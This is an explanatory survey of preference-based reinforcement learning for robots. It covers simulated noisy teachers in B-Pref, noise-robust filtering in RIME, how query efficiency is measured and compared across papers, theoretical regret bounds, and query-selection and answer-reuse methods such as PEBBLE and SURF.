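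A rationality constant of 1 therefore means different things in different suites. With Meta-World's 0 to 10 reward, a 25-step segment can earn up to 250 points, and an average difference of only 0.4 points per step produces a 10-point gap between two segments. In the DeepMind Control Suite, a 50-step segment can earn at most 50 points, so the same gap is a fifth of the range. The random teacher should be close to an oracle on many Meta-World queries and make far more errors on walking tasks. A study that uses this teacher needs to report how many answers were wrong, because the rationality constant alone doesn't determine the error rate.

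### What the errors do to training

Lee and colleagues used the six teachers to compare PEBBLE with PrefPPO, their new version of Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method. Unlike PrefPPO, PEBBLE reuses old experience. To make the comparison fair, they gave both methods the same period of exploration before the first query and the same way of choosing queries. The tasks were walking with a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot (Quadruped), pressing a button, and sweeping an object into a hole.

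PEBBLE did better on most tasks, especially the two with a robot arm. Both methods learned fairly well from the oracle, equal and skip teachers but often did badly with the mistake and random teachers, which give wrong answers. On Quadruped, the equal and skip teachers produced better results than the oracle. Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which trains the reward model on slightly less certain versions of the answers, but it barely reduced the harm from mistakes.

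They published their results for each teacher as graphs. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) reran PEBBLE with the same code and reported the results as numbers in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*. Their scores compare PEBBLE with SAC trained on the true reward, averaged over training and over ten runs. A score of 1 means that PEBBLE performed as well as SAC.

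| Task and number of queries | Oracle | Equal | Skip | Myopic | Random | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | 0.94 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Press a button, 20,000 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Sweep into a hole, 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.22 |

The random teacher lowered the score a lot on Quadruped and not at all on pressing a button, as the difference in reward scale would suggest. But scale can't be the whole explanation, because the walker's score hardly fell even though its rewards have the same range as Quadruped's. The last row is hard to interpret, partly because individual runs on that task varied a lot. The oracle came second to last with 10,000 queries, but with 20,000 it scored 0.53 and beat the random and myopic teachers, which both scored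 0.47.

The mistake teacher had the lowest score in every row. On Quadruped, PEBBLE scored about the same with 2,000 answers from the mistake teacher as with 500 from the oracle, which gave a score of 0.56. On the walker, it scored slightly higher with 1,000 answers from the mistake teacher than with 500 from the oracle. In theory, an answer that is wrong 10% of the time carries at most 0.53 bits, compared with one bit for a reliable answer, so even an ideal learner could need nearly twice as many queries. PEBBLE needed about twice as many on the walker and four times as many on Quadruped.

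The benefit from ties is smaller but consistent. Metcalf and colleagues tested eleven combinations of task and budget on the first three tasks in the table, and the equal teacher beat the oracle in all of them. One likely reason is that the oracle gives the same label whether one segment is better by 0.01 points or by 100, so the reward model is trained to separate segments that hardly differ. A tie indicates that the returns are close. A query with three possible answers can also carry up to 1.58 bits.

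The equal teacher recognises ties by comparing exact returns, but a person who sees two similar clips may pick one anyway. The results therefore don't show that adding an "equal" button for people would help as much.

#### What the six teachers leave out

Lee and colleagues tested one error at a time to isolate its effect, and they acknowledge that the simulated teachers may all differ from a real person. Their program can combine errors, but the results don't show what happens when a short-sighted teacher also makes mistakes. They gave the robot exact measurements and dense rewards, leaving camera images and sparse rewards for later work. They also didn't examine whether a learned reward still works if the physics or the starting position changes.

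The error settings are also constant. The mistake teacher is as accurate on its 20,000th answer as on its first, and no more likely to err on a difficult pair than on an obvious one.

### Training that expects mistakes

A mistaken answer can change the reward model a lot, so *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tries to filter mistakes out. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual wrong labels, so an answer that strongly contradicts a partly trained model is more likely to be wrong.

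RIME adds this filter to PEBBLE. Before each update, it sorts all the answers collected so far by their loss.

- If the loss is below a lower threshold, RIME trusts the answer and trains on it.
- If the loss is above 6.9, RIME reverses the answer and trains on the reversed version. At that point the model had given the teacher's answer a probability of less than 1 in 1,000.
- If the loss is in between, RIME leaves the answer out of that update.

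The lower threshold comes from a short proof. Suppose the loss on every correct answer is at most $\rho$. The model then gives each correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$. If the teacher gives the wrong answer instead, its probability is at most $1 - e^{-\rho}$, and its loss is at least

$$-\ln\left(1 - e^{-\rho}\right) \approx -\ln \rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.1, for example, correct answers have a probability of at least 90% and wrong ones have a loss of at least 2.35, so any answer with a lower loss must be correct.

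In practice nobody knows which answers are correct, so RIME takes $\rho$ from the answers it accepted as correct in the previous update. It also adds a margin to the threshold, widest early in training, because the model can also give a low probability to a correct answer about unfamiliar behaviour. An early sorting error can still lead to more errors later, so RIME gives the model a better start by training it, before the first query, to predict the bonus that the robot receives for exploring new states.

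#### How much the filter helps

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on six tasks with a mistake teacher at five error rates up to 30%. Averaged over those rates, RIME succeeded at pressing a button in 86% of attempts, compared with 50% for PEBBLE. RIME also did better on four of the other tasks, and the two methods did equally well on the sixth, in which a two-legged robot runs.

These averages don't show the full effect of the errors, because both methods got at least twice as many queries when the error rate reached 20%. The next table shows success rates in per cent for pressing a button, with 10,000 queries in all but the last column.

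| Method | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 30% wrong, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 93.1 | 21.6 | 17.8 | 22.0 |
| RIME | 99.9 | 92.2 | 38.8 | 80.0 |

When 20% of the answers are wrong, training succeeds with the filter and fails without it. The filter needs more answers to separate correct ones from wrong ones when the error rate rises to 30%. This is even clearer in the task of hammering in a nail. With 30% wrong answers and 20,000 queries, RIME succeeded in 2% of attempts and PEBBLE in 16%. With 80,000 queries, RIME reached 59% and PEBBLE 9%.

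More queries don't always make up for wrong answers. RIME failed on the walker when 45% of the answers were wrong and on the running task at 40%, even with ten times as many queries. An answer that is wrong 45% of the time carries at most 0.007 bits of information, so it would take about 140 such answers to match one reliable answer.

#### Efficient methods suffered more

Cheng and colleagues also tested SURF, RUNE and MRN, three extensions of PEBBLE designed to need fewer queries. Averaged over the five error rates, all three did worse than PEBBLE on all six tasks. The researchers conclude that designing these methods for efficiency made them rely too heavily on accurate answers.

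With an oracle teacher, Metcalf and colleagues found the opposite for two of the methods, SURF and MRN, which averaged 0.55 and 0.57 over five tasks and two budgets, compared with 0.46 for PEBBLE. The two teams used different budgets, so this isn't a clean reversal, but it is a good reason not to assume that the method that is most efficient with an oracle will also be most efficient with people.

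The harm from a given error rate also depends on how many answers the method receives. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports that MRN succeeded at pressing a button in 16% of attempts when 10% of the answers were wrong, and in 2% when 15% were wrong. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, PEBBLE reached 93% with 10% of answers wrong, but it received 10,000 answers. MRN received only 100 for this task in the other tests in *Residual Reward Models*.

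Both that work and *TREND* (2025) reduced the damage from wrong answers by adding information from another source. The former combined the learned reward with a rough hand-written one, based on distances to the object and the goal, which raised MRN's results from 16% to 99% and from 2% to 46%. *TREND* gave the robot one to three expert demonstrations and trained three reward models that select reliable answers for one another. The robot succeeded in over 80% of attempts on three Meta-World tasks with 40% of the answers wrong.

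### Mistakes that depend on the clips

RIME's tests used simulated teachers that were equally likely to misjudge any pair of clips. People probably make more mistakes when two clips look alike or the important detail is hard to see. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) therefore built teachers whose chance of error depends on the clips, while keeping the overall error rate fixed.

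In one version, the teacher gives wrong answers on the pairs whose predicted returns are closest. On the running task with 30% wrong answers, RIME's return was 473 when mistakes were spread evenly and 182 with this teacher. At 40%, the returns were 309 and 2. On the walker at 30%, however, the return was higher with this teacher, at 498 compared with 363. In another version, the teacher is more likely to make mistakes when the two clips have similar recorded states and actions. At error rates of 20% to 40%, these mistakes hurt the walker's performance less than evenly spread ones, probably because confusing two nearly identical clips gives the model little false information.

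The first version works better as a stress test than as an imitation of a person, because a person can't see the reward model's predictions and so can't err exactly where the model is least sure. *B-Pref*'s random teacher already makes most of its errors on close pairs, but it measures closeness by the true return.

Li and colleagues also compared RIME with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, none of which has a filter. RIME failed to come first 94% of the time on the running task, 63% on the walker and 56% on Quadruped. They take this as evidence that filters built for evenly spread mistakes can fail on other kinds. But a random ranking of four methods would leave RIME out of first place 75% of the time, so only the result on the running task strongly supports that conclusion. SURF often did worst. It creates extra training labels from the reward model's own predictions, which may multiply the teacher's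 mistakes.

### The same errors on single clips

Some systems ask people to label a single clip as good or bad instead of comparing two. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) adapted all five errors to this format. Each simulated user scores a clip from 0 to 1 on its own mix of three qualities, such as stability and energy efficiency, and labels it good if the score is above 0.5.

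| Error | Comparing two clips (*B-Pref*) | Labelling one clip (Kim and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | odds depend on the gap between the clips | odds depend on the distance from 0.5 |
| Short-sightedness | later steps count more | later steps count more |
| Mistake | reverses the preference | swaps good and bad |
| Skip | discards the query if both clips are poor | deletes labels at random |
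| Tie | the two returns are close | the score is close to 0.5 |

The adapted skip no longer depends on the quality of the clip. However, Kim and colleagues mix the errors, which the tests in *B-Pref* did not. They draw one of the five error types at random for each label. They use two levels of severity, which alter 16% and 28% of the labels.

Reward scale matters here too, because the milder level keeps *B-Pref*'s rationality of 1 but a score can never be more than 0.5 away from the threshold. When the random error applies, even a perfect clip is therefore labelled "good" only 62% of the time, and a borderline clip half the time. This error affects a fifth of the labels and gets 38% to 50% of them wrong, so it accounts for roughly half of the 16% error rate, although it is only one of five errors in the mixture.

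Kim and colleagues used these labels to test a method that groups users with similar preferences and learns one reward model per group. With 30 simulated users on four locomotion tasks, learning models for three or five groups generally satisfied users better than learning one shared model or a separate model for each user. This advantage largely held at both error levels. They haven't yet tested the method with real people.

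## How is query efficiency calculated, and what counts as a query?

When a paper reports that its method needs a sixth or a twentieth of the usual queries, that fraction depends on which labels the researchers counted and how they turned training runs into a score. There are several ways to score the runs, and they can rank the same two methods differently.

### Measures and their verdicts

Two hypothetical methods, A and B, learn the same task. For each feedback budget, researchers train several robots from scratch and average the success rates of the finished policies.

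| Feedback budget | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 40% | 60% | 70% | 72% | 74% |
| Method B | 5% | 20% | 55% | 85% | 95% |

Write $J(N)$ for the performance of a method with a budget of $N$ queries. The simplest measure is $J(N)$ at one chosen budget. Another is the smallest budget that reaches a chosen threshold $\tau$:

$$N_\tau = \min\{N : J(N) \ge \tau\}$$

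An estimate of how many queries a method needs is only as precise as the set of budgets tested. Method A first passes 50% at 500 queries, and the next lower budget tested was 250, so it could need anywhere from 251 to 500.

The area under the learning curve avoids choosing a single budget or threshold. Divided by the largest budget, it gives the average height of the curve:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_{\max}} \int_0^{N_{\max}} J(N)\, dN$$

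You can calculate it from the table by joining the points with straight lines, starting from 0% at zero queries. The areas of the three pieces under A's curve up to 1,000 queries are 20 × 250, 50 × 250 and 65 × 500. They add up to 50,000, and dividing by 1,000 gives 50%.

| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with 500 queries | 60% | 20% | A |
| Success with 2,000 queries | 72% | 85% | B |
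| Queries to reach 50% | 500 | 1,000 | A |
| Queries to reach 80% | never | 2,000 | B |
| Area up to 1,000 queries | 50.0% | 22.5% | A |
| Area up to 4,000 queries | 66.8% | 68.1% | B |

Either method can do better on each measure, depending on the budget or threshold. This also happens with real methods. In the nail-hammering test, the ranking of PEBBLE and RIME reversed when the budget rose from 20,000 to 80,000 queries. More often, the same method stays ahead but the gap changes size. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) compared an extension of PEBBLE, also called SURF, with the original on the two-legged walker, using 50, 100, 200 and 400 queries. SURF did better at all four budgets, but its advantage was largest at 50 and 100.

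Many published learning curves have the robot's training steps on the horizontal axis. The area under such a curve is larger when a method learns earlier in training, however many queries it uses. Hejna and Sadigh also plot success against the number of queries answered so far, but this differs from $J(N)$ because a robot that has received 500 of its 4,000 answers is still in the middle of training, while a robot with a budget of 500 keeps practising after its last answer. Reading $J(500)$ off the longer run will therefore usually underestimate the method's performance.

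#### Dividing by SAC

Returns differ in scale from task to task, so in *B-Pref* Lee and colleagues divide them by the return of reinforcement learning on the ground-truth reward:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{G_{\text{preferences}}}{G_{\text{ground truth}}}$$

If SAC earns 900 with the true reward and the preference method earns 720, the score is 0.8. That sounds less impressive if a robot moving at random already earns 500. Hejna and Sadigh therefore subtract the random policy's return first:

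$$\frac{G_{\text{preferences}} - G_{\text{random}}}{G_{\text{ground truth}} - G_{\text{random}}} = \frac{720 - 500}{900 - 500} = 0.55$$

Subtracting the random policy's score is essential when rewards are negative. In one of the tasks, an arm has to reach a hidden target, and the reward is minus the distance to it. Suppose SAC scores −50, the preference method −100, and a random policy −300. The plain ratio of the preference method's score to SAC's is 2, which would normally mean the preference method did twice as well, but it did worse. Subtracting the random policy's score from both gives 200 / 250, or 0.8.

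If returns are positive, neither formula changes the order of methods on a single task, because each applies the same calculation to every method. Averaging over several tasks can change the order, because tasks on which SAC did badly get too much weight.

### How many runs are enough

Two runs of the same method can end very differently, because the network's starting weights and the robot's early exploration are random. Suppose each run either learns the task completely or fails completely, and 70% of runs succeed. If researchers compared this method with a copy of itself, using five runs each, the two success rates would differ by 40 percentage points or more about 30% of the time. With ten runs each, this would happen about 8% of the time.

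Park and colleagues used five runs per method, as did Hejna and Sadigh in their Meta-World tests with a simulated teacher. When a person gave the answers, Hejna and Sadigh could do only two. With two runs each, the identical methods in the example above would differ by at least 50 points more than half the time.

In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues used ten runs and reported the *interquartile mean*, which is the average score after the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring quarters of the runs are dropped. If eight runs have success rates of 0, 0, 88, 90, 90, 92, 94 and 96%, the ordinary mean is 69%. The interquartile mean leaves out both zeros, the 94 and the 96, so it is 90%.

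A single outlier run moves the interquartile mean much less than the ordinary mean, so the interquartile mean is more stable for comparing algorithms. But the 90% figure is misleading for someone about to train a single robot, because two of the eight runs learned nothing. Lee and colleagues also report the mean, the median and 95% confidence intervals, which they estimate by repeatedly resampling the ten runs at random. Readers who want to know how often training fails still need the individual scores.

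### Twenty times fewer than what?

Suppose a third hypothetical method, C, reaches 85% with 200 queries. Method B reached 85% with 2,000, so C needs 10 times fewer queries. Comparing C with B's largest budget, 4,000 queries, would instead give a factor of 20, and that would be the only factor available if nobody had tested B below 4,000. Method A never reaches 85%, so no factor can be calculated for a comparison with A.

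The published comparisons with PEBBLE use query budgets that researchers chose to test, which may not be the fewest queries each method needs. In *SURF*, Park and colleagues matched SAC on opening a window with 400 queries and report that PEBBLE needs 2,500, about six times as many. But 2,500 was the smallest of the three budgets that Lee and colleagues tested on that task in *PEBBLE* (the others were 5,000 and 10,000), and they didn't state a minimum. Park and colleagues also ran PEBBLE with 400 queries, and it fell far behind SAC. If 2,500 is enough, PEBBLE therefore needs somewhere between 400 and 2,500. SURF may also need fewer than 400, so the true ratio could be smaller or larger than six.

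Hejna and Sadigh write that PEBBLE needs 25,000 queries to open a drawer. Lee and colleagues tested budgets of 25,000 and 50,000 queries for this task, so this is again the smaller one. For their main result, however, Hejna and Sadigh compare their method with PEBBLE at its largest budgets. They report that their method, which starts from a reward model trained on other tasks, needs 20 times fewer queries.

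| Task | Hejna and Sadigh | PEBBLE's smallest and largest budgets | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 500 | 2,500 and 10,000 | 5 to 20 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 2,500 | 25,000 and 50,000 | 10 to 20 |
| Open a drawer | 1,000 | 25,000 and 50,000 | 25 to 50 |

For the drawer task, a factor of 20 is too low by either comparison. For the button-pressing task, the method didn't match SAC's final performance, so no factor can be calculated for reaching that level.

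They also ran PEBBLE themselves, which made for a fairer test. PEBBLE didn't learn a useful policy with the same small query budgets as their method, but it roughly matched their method with 20 times as many queries. The new method clearly made better use of its answers, but these tests don't show whether PEBBLE would have caught up with only five or ten times as many queries. On three of the six tasks, including sweeping, their method did nearly as well with half its budget, which would raise the factor from 20 to 40.

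Testing both methods at several budgets would give a stronger comparison, if the budgets were spaced closely enough to show where each method first reaches the same success rate. Each extra budget requires another set of runs, which is easy with a simulated teacher but takes a lot of time and labor with people.

### Labels and clips outside the count

Even a carefully plotted curve can leave out some of the resources a method uses. In these invented examples, method B needs fewer queries by the usual count, but method A uses fewer resources overall once the missing items are included.

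| Left out | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped queries | 500 answers from 526 queries | 450 answers from 750 queries |
| Pre-training labels | 2,000 per task, none beforehand | 200 per task after 50,000 beforehand; dearer until the 28th task |
| Tuning | 1,000 answers, one setting tried | 500 answers for each of eight settings, 4,000 in all |
| Clips watched | 1,000 ratings, 1,000 clips | 700 comparisons, 1,400 clips |

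#### Skipped queries

Skipped queries still take a person's time, because the person has to watch both clips before deciding to skip. Hejna and Sadigh count skips towards the query budget. So does the procedure Lee and colleagues published in *B-Pref*, which asks a fixed number of queries per session regardless of the replies. Counting only usable answers favours methods that ask hard questions, because their skipped queries are left out of the total. One such method is choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement. Hejna and Sadigh found that people often could not see a difference between the clips chosen this way.

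#### Labels from the reward model

SURF also trains on pairs that the teacher never sees. When the budget is below 1,000 queries, Park and colleagues draw 100 unlabelled pairs for every query, or 40,000 for the 400 queries on the window task. The reward model predicts the teacher's answer for each unlabelled pair, and SURF trains on the pair only if the model's confidence is above 99%, or 99.9% on some tasks.

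Leaving these labels out is reasonable if the aim is to measure human effort, because nobody has to watch the clips. Counting them would make SURF look much less query-efficient than PEBBLE, although it needs no more labels from the teacher. But they do complicate the learning curve, because Park and colleagues draw only ten unlabelled pairs per query at 1,000 queries and above. A curve that crosses this point therefore combines two versions of the method.

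#### Labels for pre-training

Hejna and Sadigh pre-trained their reward model on ten other Meta-World tasks, with 25 variations of each and 6,000 labelled comparisons per variation, for a total of 1.5 million labels. Their budgets for the six new tasks total 4,900 queries, compared with 98,000 for PEBBLE at 20 times the budget. The difference of 93,100 queries is about 6% of the number of labels used in pre-training.

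A program produced the 1.5 million labels from existing rewards, so they required no human answers. For a laboratory that already has ten solved tasks with rewards, the new method needs fewer human answers than PEBBLE from the first new task. If people had to supply the same labels, the new method would need fewer answers in total only after about 97 new tasks. That estimate assumes all 1.5 million labels were necessary, which may well be wrong.

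#### Labels for tuning

The query budget reported in a paper normally covers one training run with settings that already work. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues tuned every algorithm separately for each task. For PrefPPO on the Meta-World tasks, they considered four intervals between feedback sessions and five session sizes. Trying all 20 combinations once, with 10,000 queries each, would take 200,000 queries.

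The tests of SURF's settings were smaller but still used many more answers than the budget for a single run. On the walker, Park and colleagues tried ten combinations of settings with five runs each. At 100 simulated answers per run, that took 5,000 answers. Most settings made little difference, so a new user might be able to skip the tuning. If a method works only after careful tuning, leaving these answers out of the count understates the queries it needs by much more.

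Someone training a robot for a new task also has no ground-truth return for comparing the settings. They would have to judge the finished robots themselves, and the query count leaves out this extra human time.

#### Two clips or one

A person watches two clips to make a comparison but only one to give a rating, such as the good-or-bad labels of Kim and colleagues. Counting each as one query favours comparisons if watching takes most of the time. Counting each clip as a query would favour ratings, even if comparisons are easier to answer.

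The amount of behaviour in each query also depends on clip length. Lee and colleagues used 10-step clips for PEBBLE in Meta-World, and Park and colleagues used 60-step clips for SURF. Each query shows two clips, so on the window-opening task PEBBLE's 2,500 queries contain 50,000 steps of behaviour (2,500 × 2 × 10) and SURF's 400 contain 48,000 (400 × 2 × 60), almost as many steps in about a sixth as many queries.

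SURF's advantage doesn't come only from longer clips, because PEBBLE still did much worse when Park and colleagues ran it with 400 queries and 50-step clips. But the factor of six comes from comparing results across papers, and it would nearly disappear if efficiency were measured by the amount of footage instead of the number of queries.

### What theory can guarantee

Experiments measure how many queries a method used on particular tasks. Theorists instead try to prove how the number must grow as a problem gets harder. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove such a result under three main assumptions:

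- The true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, such as speed or distance to the goal. Only the weights are unknown.
- The teacher compares whole runs of behaviour and answers at random with the odds given by the Bradley-Terry formula.
- A reinforcement learning algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward it receives.

In each round, the algorithm estimates the reward weights from all the answers so far. It then draws a random set of weights around that estimate, with more variation where the answers give little information, and trains a policy for the resulting reward. The teacher compares one run of this policy with one run of the previous policy. The random draw makes the robot try behaviour that might be better than the current best guess.

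The result concerns *regret*, the total amount by which the policies fall short of the best possible one during learning. If $V^*$ is the best achievable expected return, and $V_t$ and $V'_t$ are the expected returns of the two policies in round $t$, then the regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( V^* - \frac{V_t + V'_t}{2} \right)$$

For example, if the best return is 100 and the two policies earn 60 and 80, that round adds 30. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

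$$R(T) \le O\left(\sqrt{\kappa\, d^3\, T \log^3(dT/\delta)}\right)$$

The $O$ means "up to a constant factor". Dividing by $T$ gives the average shortfall per round, which shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the guaranteed average shortfall takes four times as many rounds, and keeping it the same with twice as many features takes eight times as many rounds. In this version of the algorithm, each round uses one query.

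The constant $\kappa$ depends on how predictable the teacher's answers can be. It is one divided by the smallest slope of the Bradley-Terry curve over the range of possible differences in return. The slope is 1/4 at even odds, so $\kappa$ is 4 if all returns are nearly equal. If returns can differ by 10 points, $\kappa$ is about 22,000. A nearly certain answer shows which run was better but gives very little information about how much better it was.

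#### Why the bound doesn't predict Meta-World counts

The bound has to cover the hardest problem that satisfies the assumptions, and a particular task may be far easier. In the extreme case of an oracle teacher, the Bradley-Terry curve is infinitely steep, so $\kappa$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Yet PEBBLE generally learns better from an oracle than from a teacher that makes mistakes.

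The theorem's assumptions also don't match the experiments. PEBBLE's reward model is a neural network that has to learn its own features, so there is no suitable value of $d$ for the formula. Its teacher compares clips that are shorter than an episode, while the theorem requires comparisons of whole episodes.

The third assumption, that a nearly optimal policy is available for each new estimate of the reward, removes much of what makes robot tasks difficult. In Meta-World, SAC is still learning while the queries are being made, and if the arm has never moved the drawer, no query can show the drawer open. Some of the thousands of queries in the *PEBBLE* experiments were probably about behaviour from this early stage. The theorem does not account for such queries because it leaves policy learning to the reinforcement learning algorithm.

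Regret also differs from the benchmark scores in that it adds up every poor attempt during training, whereas a success rate usually describes the policy at the end. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues acknowledge that low total regret doesn't guarantee a good final policy, and analyse a second version of the algorithm meant to produce one.

Such bounds are more useful for comparing how algorithms scale. An earlier bound for a similar algorithm grew with $d^3$, while the new one grows with $d^{1.5}$. With ten features, this cuts the number of rounds needed to guarantee the same average shortfall by a factor of about 1,000, if the other terms are equal. This improves the proven guarantee, but the earlier algorithm may never have needed the extra queries. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also developed a version that collects pairs of runs in batches and asks only about the most informative ones. They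 report that it performed about as well as their basic algorithm with significantly fewer queries.

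## Which ways of choosing and reusing answers reduce the number of queries?

An older line of robotics research assumed that a reward is a weighted sum of known features, and it needed only dozens of answers per task. Neural reward models need many more, and researchers have since tried to reduce that number by learning more from each answer and by asking about more useful clips.

### Rewards with a few known features

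In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) used three to six features per task. For a simulated car, these were its speed, its heading, its distance from the nearest lane and its distance from another car. The algorithm only has to learn each feature's weight, which is how much it matters to the person. It keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights and chooses the question whose answer should narrow that distribution the most.

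Suppose only speed and distance from the other car matter. A hurried passenger gives speed a weight of 3 and distance a weight of 1, while a cautious passenger gives speed a weight of 1 and distance a weight of 3. Before the first question, both types are equally likely. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the following chances that each passenger picks clip A over clip B.

| Clip A compared with clip B | Hurried passenger picks A | Cautious passenger picks A | Expected information |
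|---|---|---|---|
| Faster by 1, further away by 1 | 98% | 98% | 0 bits |
| Identical | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Faster by 1, closer by 1 | 88% | 12% | 0.47 bits |
| Faster by 2, closer by 2 | 98% | 2% | 0.87 bits |

The question in the top row is useless because both passengers would give the same answer. A question about two identical clips is also useless because either passenger would be guessing, even though nobody can predict the answer. The best question is one the two passengers would answer confidently and differently. If the passenger picks clip A in the last row, the probability that they are the hurried type rises from 50% to 98%.

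The last column comes from this formula:

$$\text{information} = H\big(\mathbb{E}_w[\,p(A \mid w)\,]\big) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[\,H(p(A \mid w))\,\big]$$

Here $p(A \mid w)$ is the chance that a person with weights $w$ picks clip A, and $\mathbb{E}_w$ is the average over the possible weights. The entropy $H$ measures the uncertainty of an answer, from 0 bits for a certain answer to 1 bit for even odds. The formula subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known from the total uncertainty about the answer. For the third row, this gives 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits. Real weights can take any value, so Biyik and colleagues average over 1,000 sets of weights that fit the answers so far.

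Tens of answers can be enough because there is little to learn. With two features, only the trade-off between them affects which clip is better. If the answers are always right, each well-chosen question can halve the range of possible trade-offs, so ten questions reduce it to about a thousandth of its original size. People are less reliable, and the car has four features, so more answers are needed. In a study with ten users, about 70 answers were enough to produce safe and sensible driving. A task in which a robot tosses an object into the user's preferred basket took about 100 answers. The researchers judged both results by looking at the behaviour.

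Finding the most informative question took 36 to 146 seconds of computing, depending on the task. Biyik and colleagues cut this to about three seconds per question by choosing ten at a time from a prepared list. But the ten questions with the highest individual scores are often nearly identical, and taking them was the worst or joint worst of six methods on every task. The method that did best on four of the five tasks also penalised similarity between questions in the batch.

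#### Why this doesn't carry over to neural networks

A neural reward model can have 143,000 weights instead of four, which makes it hard to keep a reliable probability distribution over them. Most deep methods therefore train a few networks and use their disagreement as a rough measure of uncertainty.

How the answers generalise also depends on whether the features are specified in advance or learned. If a comparison of two badly driven clips shows that the passenger cares about distance from other cars, the weight learned for that specified feature applies to well-driven clips too. Biyik and colleagues could therefore take all their candidate clips from random actions, without making sure that any showed success. A neural network has to learn the relevant features from the clips, so the behaviour they show matters much more.

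### PEBBLE and the reuse of experience

PEBBLE, the 2021 method that most later work extends, is designed to make early questions more useful and to apply each new answer to everything the robot has already done.

1. Before the first query, the robot explores for about 10,000 steps. Its only reward is for novelty, calculated as the logarithm of the distance between its current state and the $k$-th closest state it has already visited.
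2. The algorithm pauses at regular intervals to ask a batch of queries. With a budget of 1,400 queries for the two-legged walker, it asks 140 every 20,000 steps.
3. It fits three reward models to the answers.
4. It uses the new reward models to recalculate the reward of every step in the robot's stored experience.
5. SAC trains the policy on this relabelled experience and on new experience until the next batch of queries.

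An untrained robot mostly twitches on the spot, so a teacher comparing clips of it has little to choose between. In the exploration phase, the robot practises reaching new states, so its clips then differ in ways a person can judge.

Relabelling keeps the stored rewards consistent. Suppose the robot nudged a drawer handle early in training, and the reward model gave that step a reward of 0.1. After more answers, the model gives the same step 0.7. If the old value stayed in storage, the critic would train on both numbers, and its estimate would end up somewhere between them. Relabelling changes the stored 0.1 to 0.7 without any new trials or queries, so one batch of answers can improve what the robot learns from its whole history.

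Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE with an oracle teacher, using ten runs per task. With 1,400 queries, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward on three locomotion tasks. PrefPPO, the updated version of the 2017 method, performed worse than its own reference even with 2,100 queries. PEBBLE also matched SAC on six Meta-World tasks, but with the much larger query budgets described earlier.

That comparison changed the exploration, the learning algorithm and the choice of queries at once. A separate test on the four-legged robot, Quadruped, isolated some of the effects. Relabelling made a large difference, and exploration before the first query improved the result further. Exploration also helped the older method on Quadruped and the walker, so its benefit doesn't depend on the rest of PEBBLE.

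### More training examples from the same answers

PEBBLE reuses the robot's experience, but its reward model still learns only from pairs that the teacher has judged. SURF gives the reward model more examples to learn from.

*Pseudo-labels* are labels that the reward model assigns with high confidence to pairs of clips the teacher never sees. If the teacher has repeatedly preferred a moving window to a waving arm, the model can label similar pairs itself. The window-opening task uses a 99.9% confidence threshold, so the predicted returns of the two clips must differ by at least 6.9. Lowering the threshold to 95% on the walker made the results worse, which is consistent with more wrong labels getting through.

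*Clip cropping* shortens the clips the teacher compared and keeps the same answer, which assumes that a small change in where a clip starts or ends won't change the teacher's preference. In SURF, the teacher compares two 60-step clips, and the model trains on pieces of 45 to 55 steps cut from them. The two pieces must have the same length but can start at different points, so one answer can produce 1,441 training pairs. These pairs overlap heavily and are far less useful than 1,441 separate answers, but they discourage the model from relying on exactly where a clip begins.

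Cropping can also make an answer wrong. If the teacher preferred a clip because the gripper closed on the handle in the last five steps, cropping may remove the grasp while the recorded preference stays the same. This may be why very wide variation in clip length worked slightly worse than moderate variation on the walker, although both did better than PEBBLE.

In Park and colleagues' tests on the window task with 400 queries, SURF reached a success rate of about 100% and PEBBLE about 50%. Both methods chose their queries by ensemble disagreement, so the difference came from how they used the answers. Pseudo-labels and cropping each helped, and using both worked best. The same was true when the task was hammering in a nail, with 10,000 queries. Across six manipulation tasks, SURF beat PEBBLE every time and matched SAC on four. An oracle answered the queries in all of these tests.

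### Choosing which clips to compare

The simplest way to choose a query is to draw two clips at random from the robot's stored experience. Other methods draw a larger set of random pairs and keep some of them.

- *Ensemble disagreement* would keep a pair if, for example, three reward models gave clip A a 95%, 50% and 5% chance of winning.
- *Entropy* keeps the pairs whose predicted odds are closest to even. It can select two identical clips, which disagreement would reject because every model would give them the same 50% chance.
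- *Coverage* ignores the predictions and picks pairs that are spread out over the behaviour in the set.
- A *hybrid* first filters the pairs by uncertainty and then spreads out the selection.

Lee and colleagues compared these methods on Quadruped in *B-Pref*, with PEBBLE as the learner and ten runs per method. Disagreement and entropy did best. Coverage did no better than random selection and took longer to compute. Adding variety to a batch helped with linear rewards, but a pair that differs from the others isn't necessarily useful to a neural reward model.

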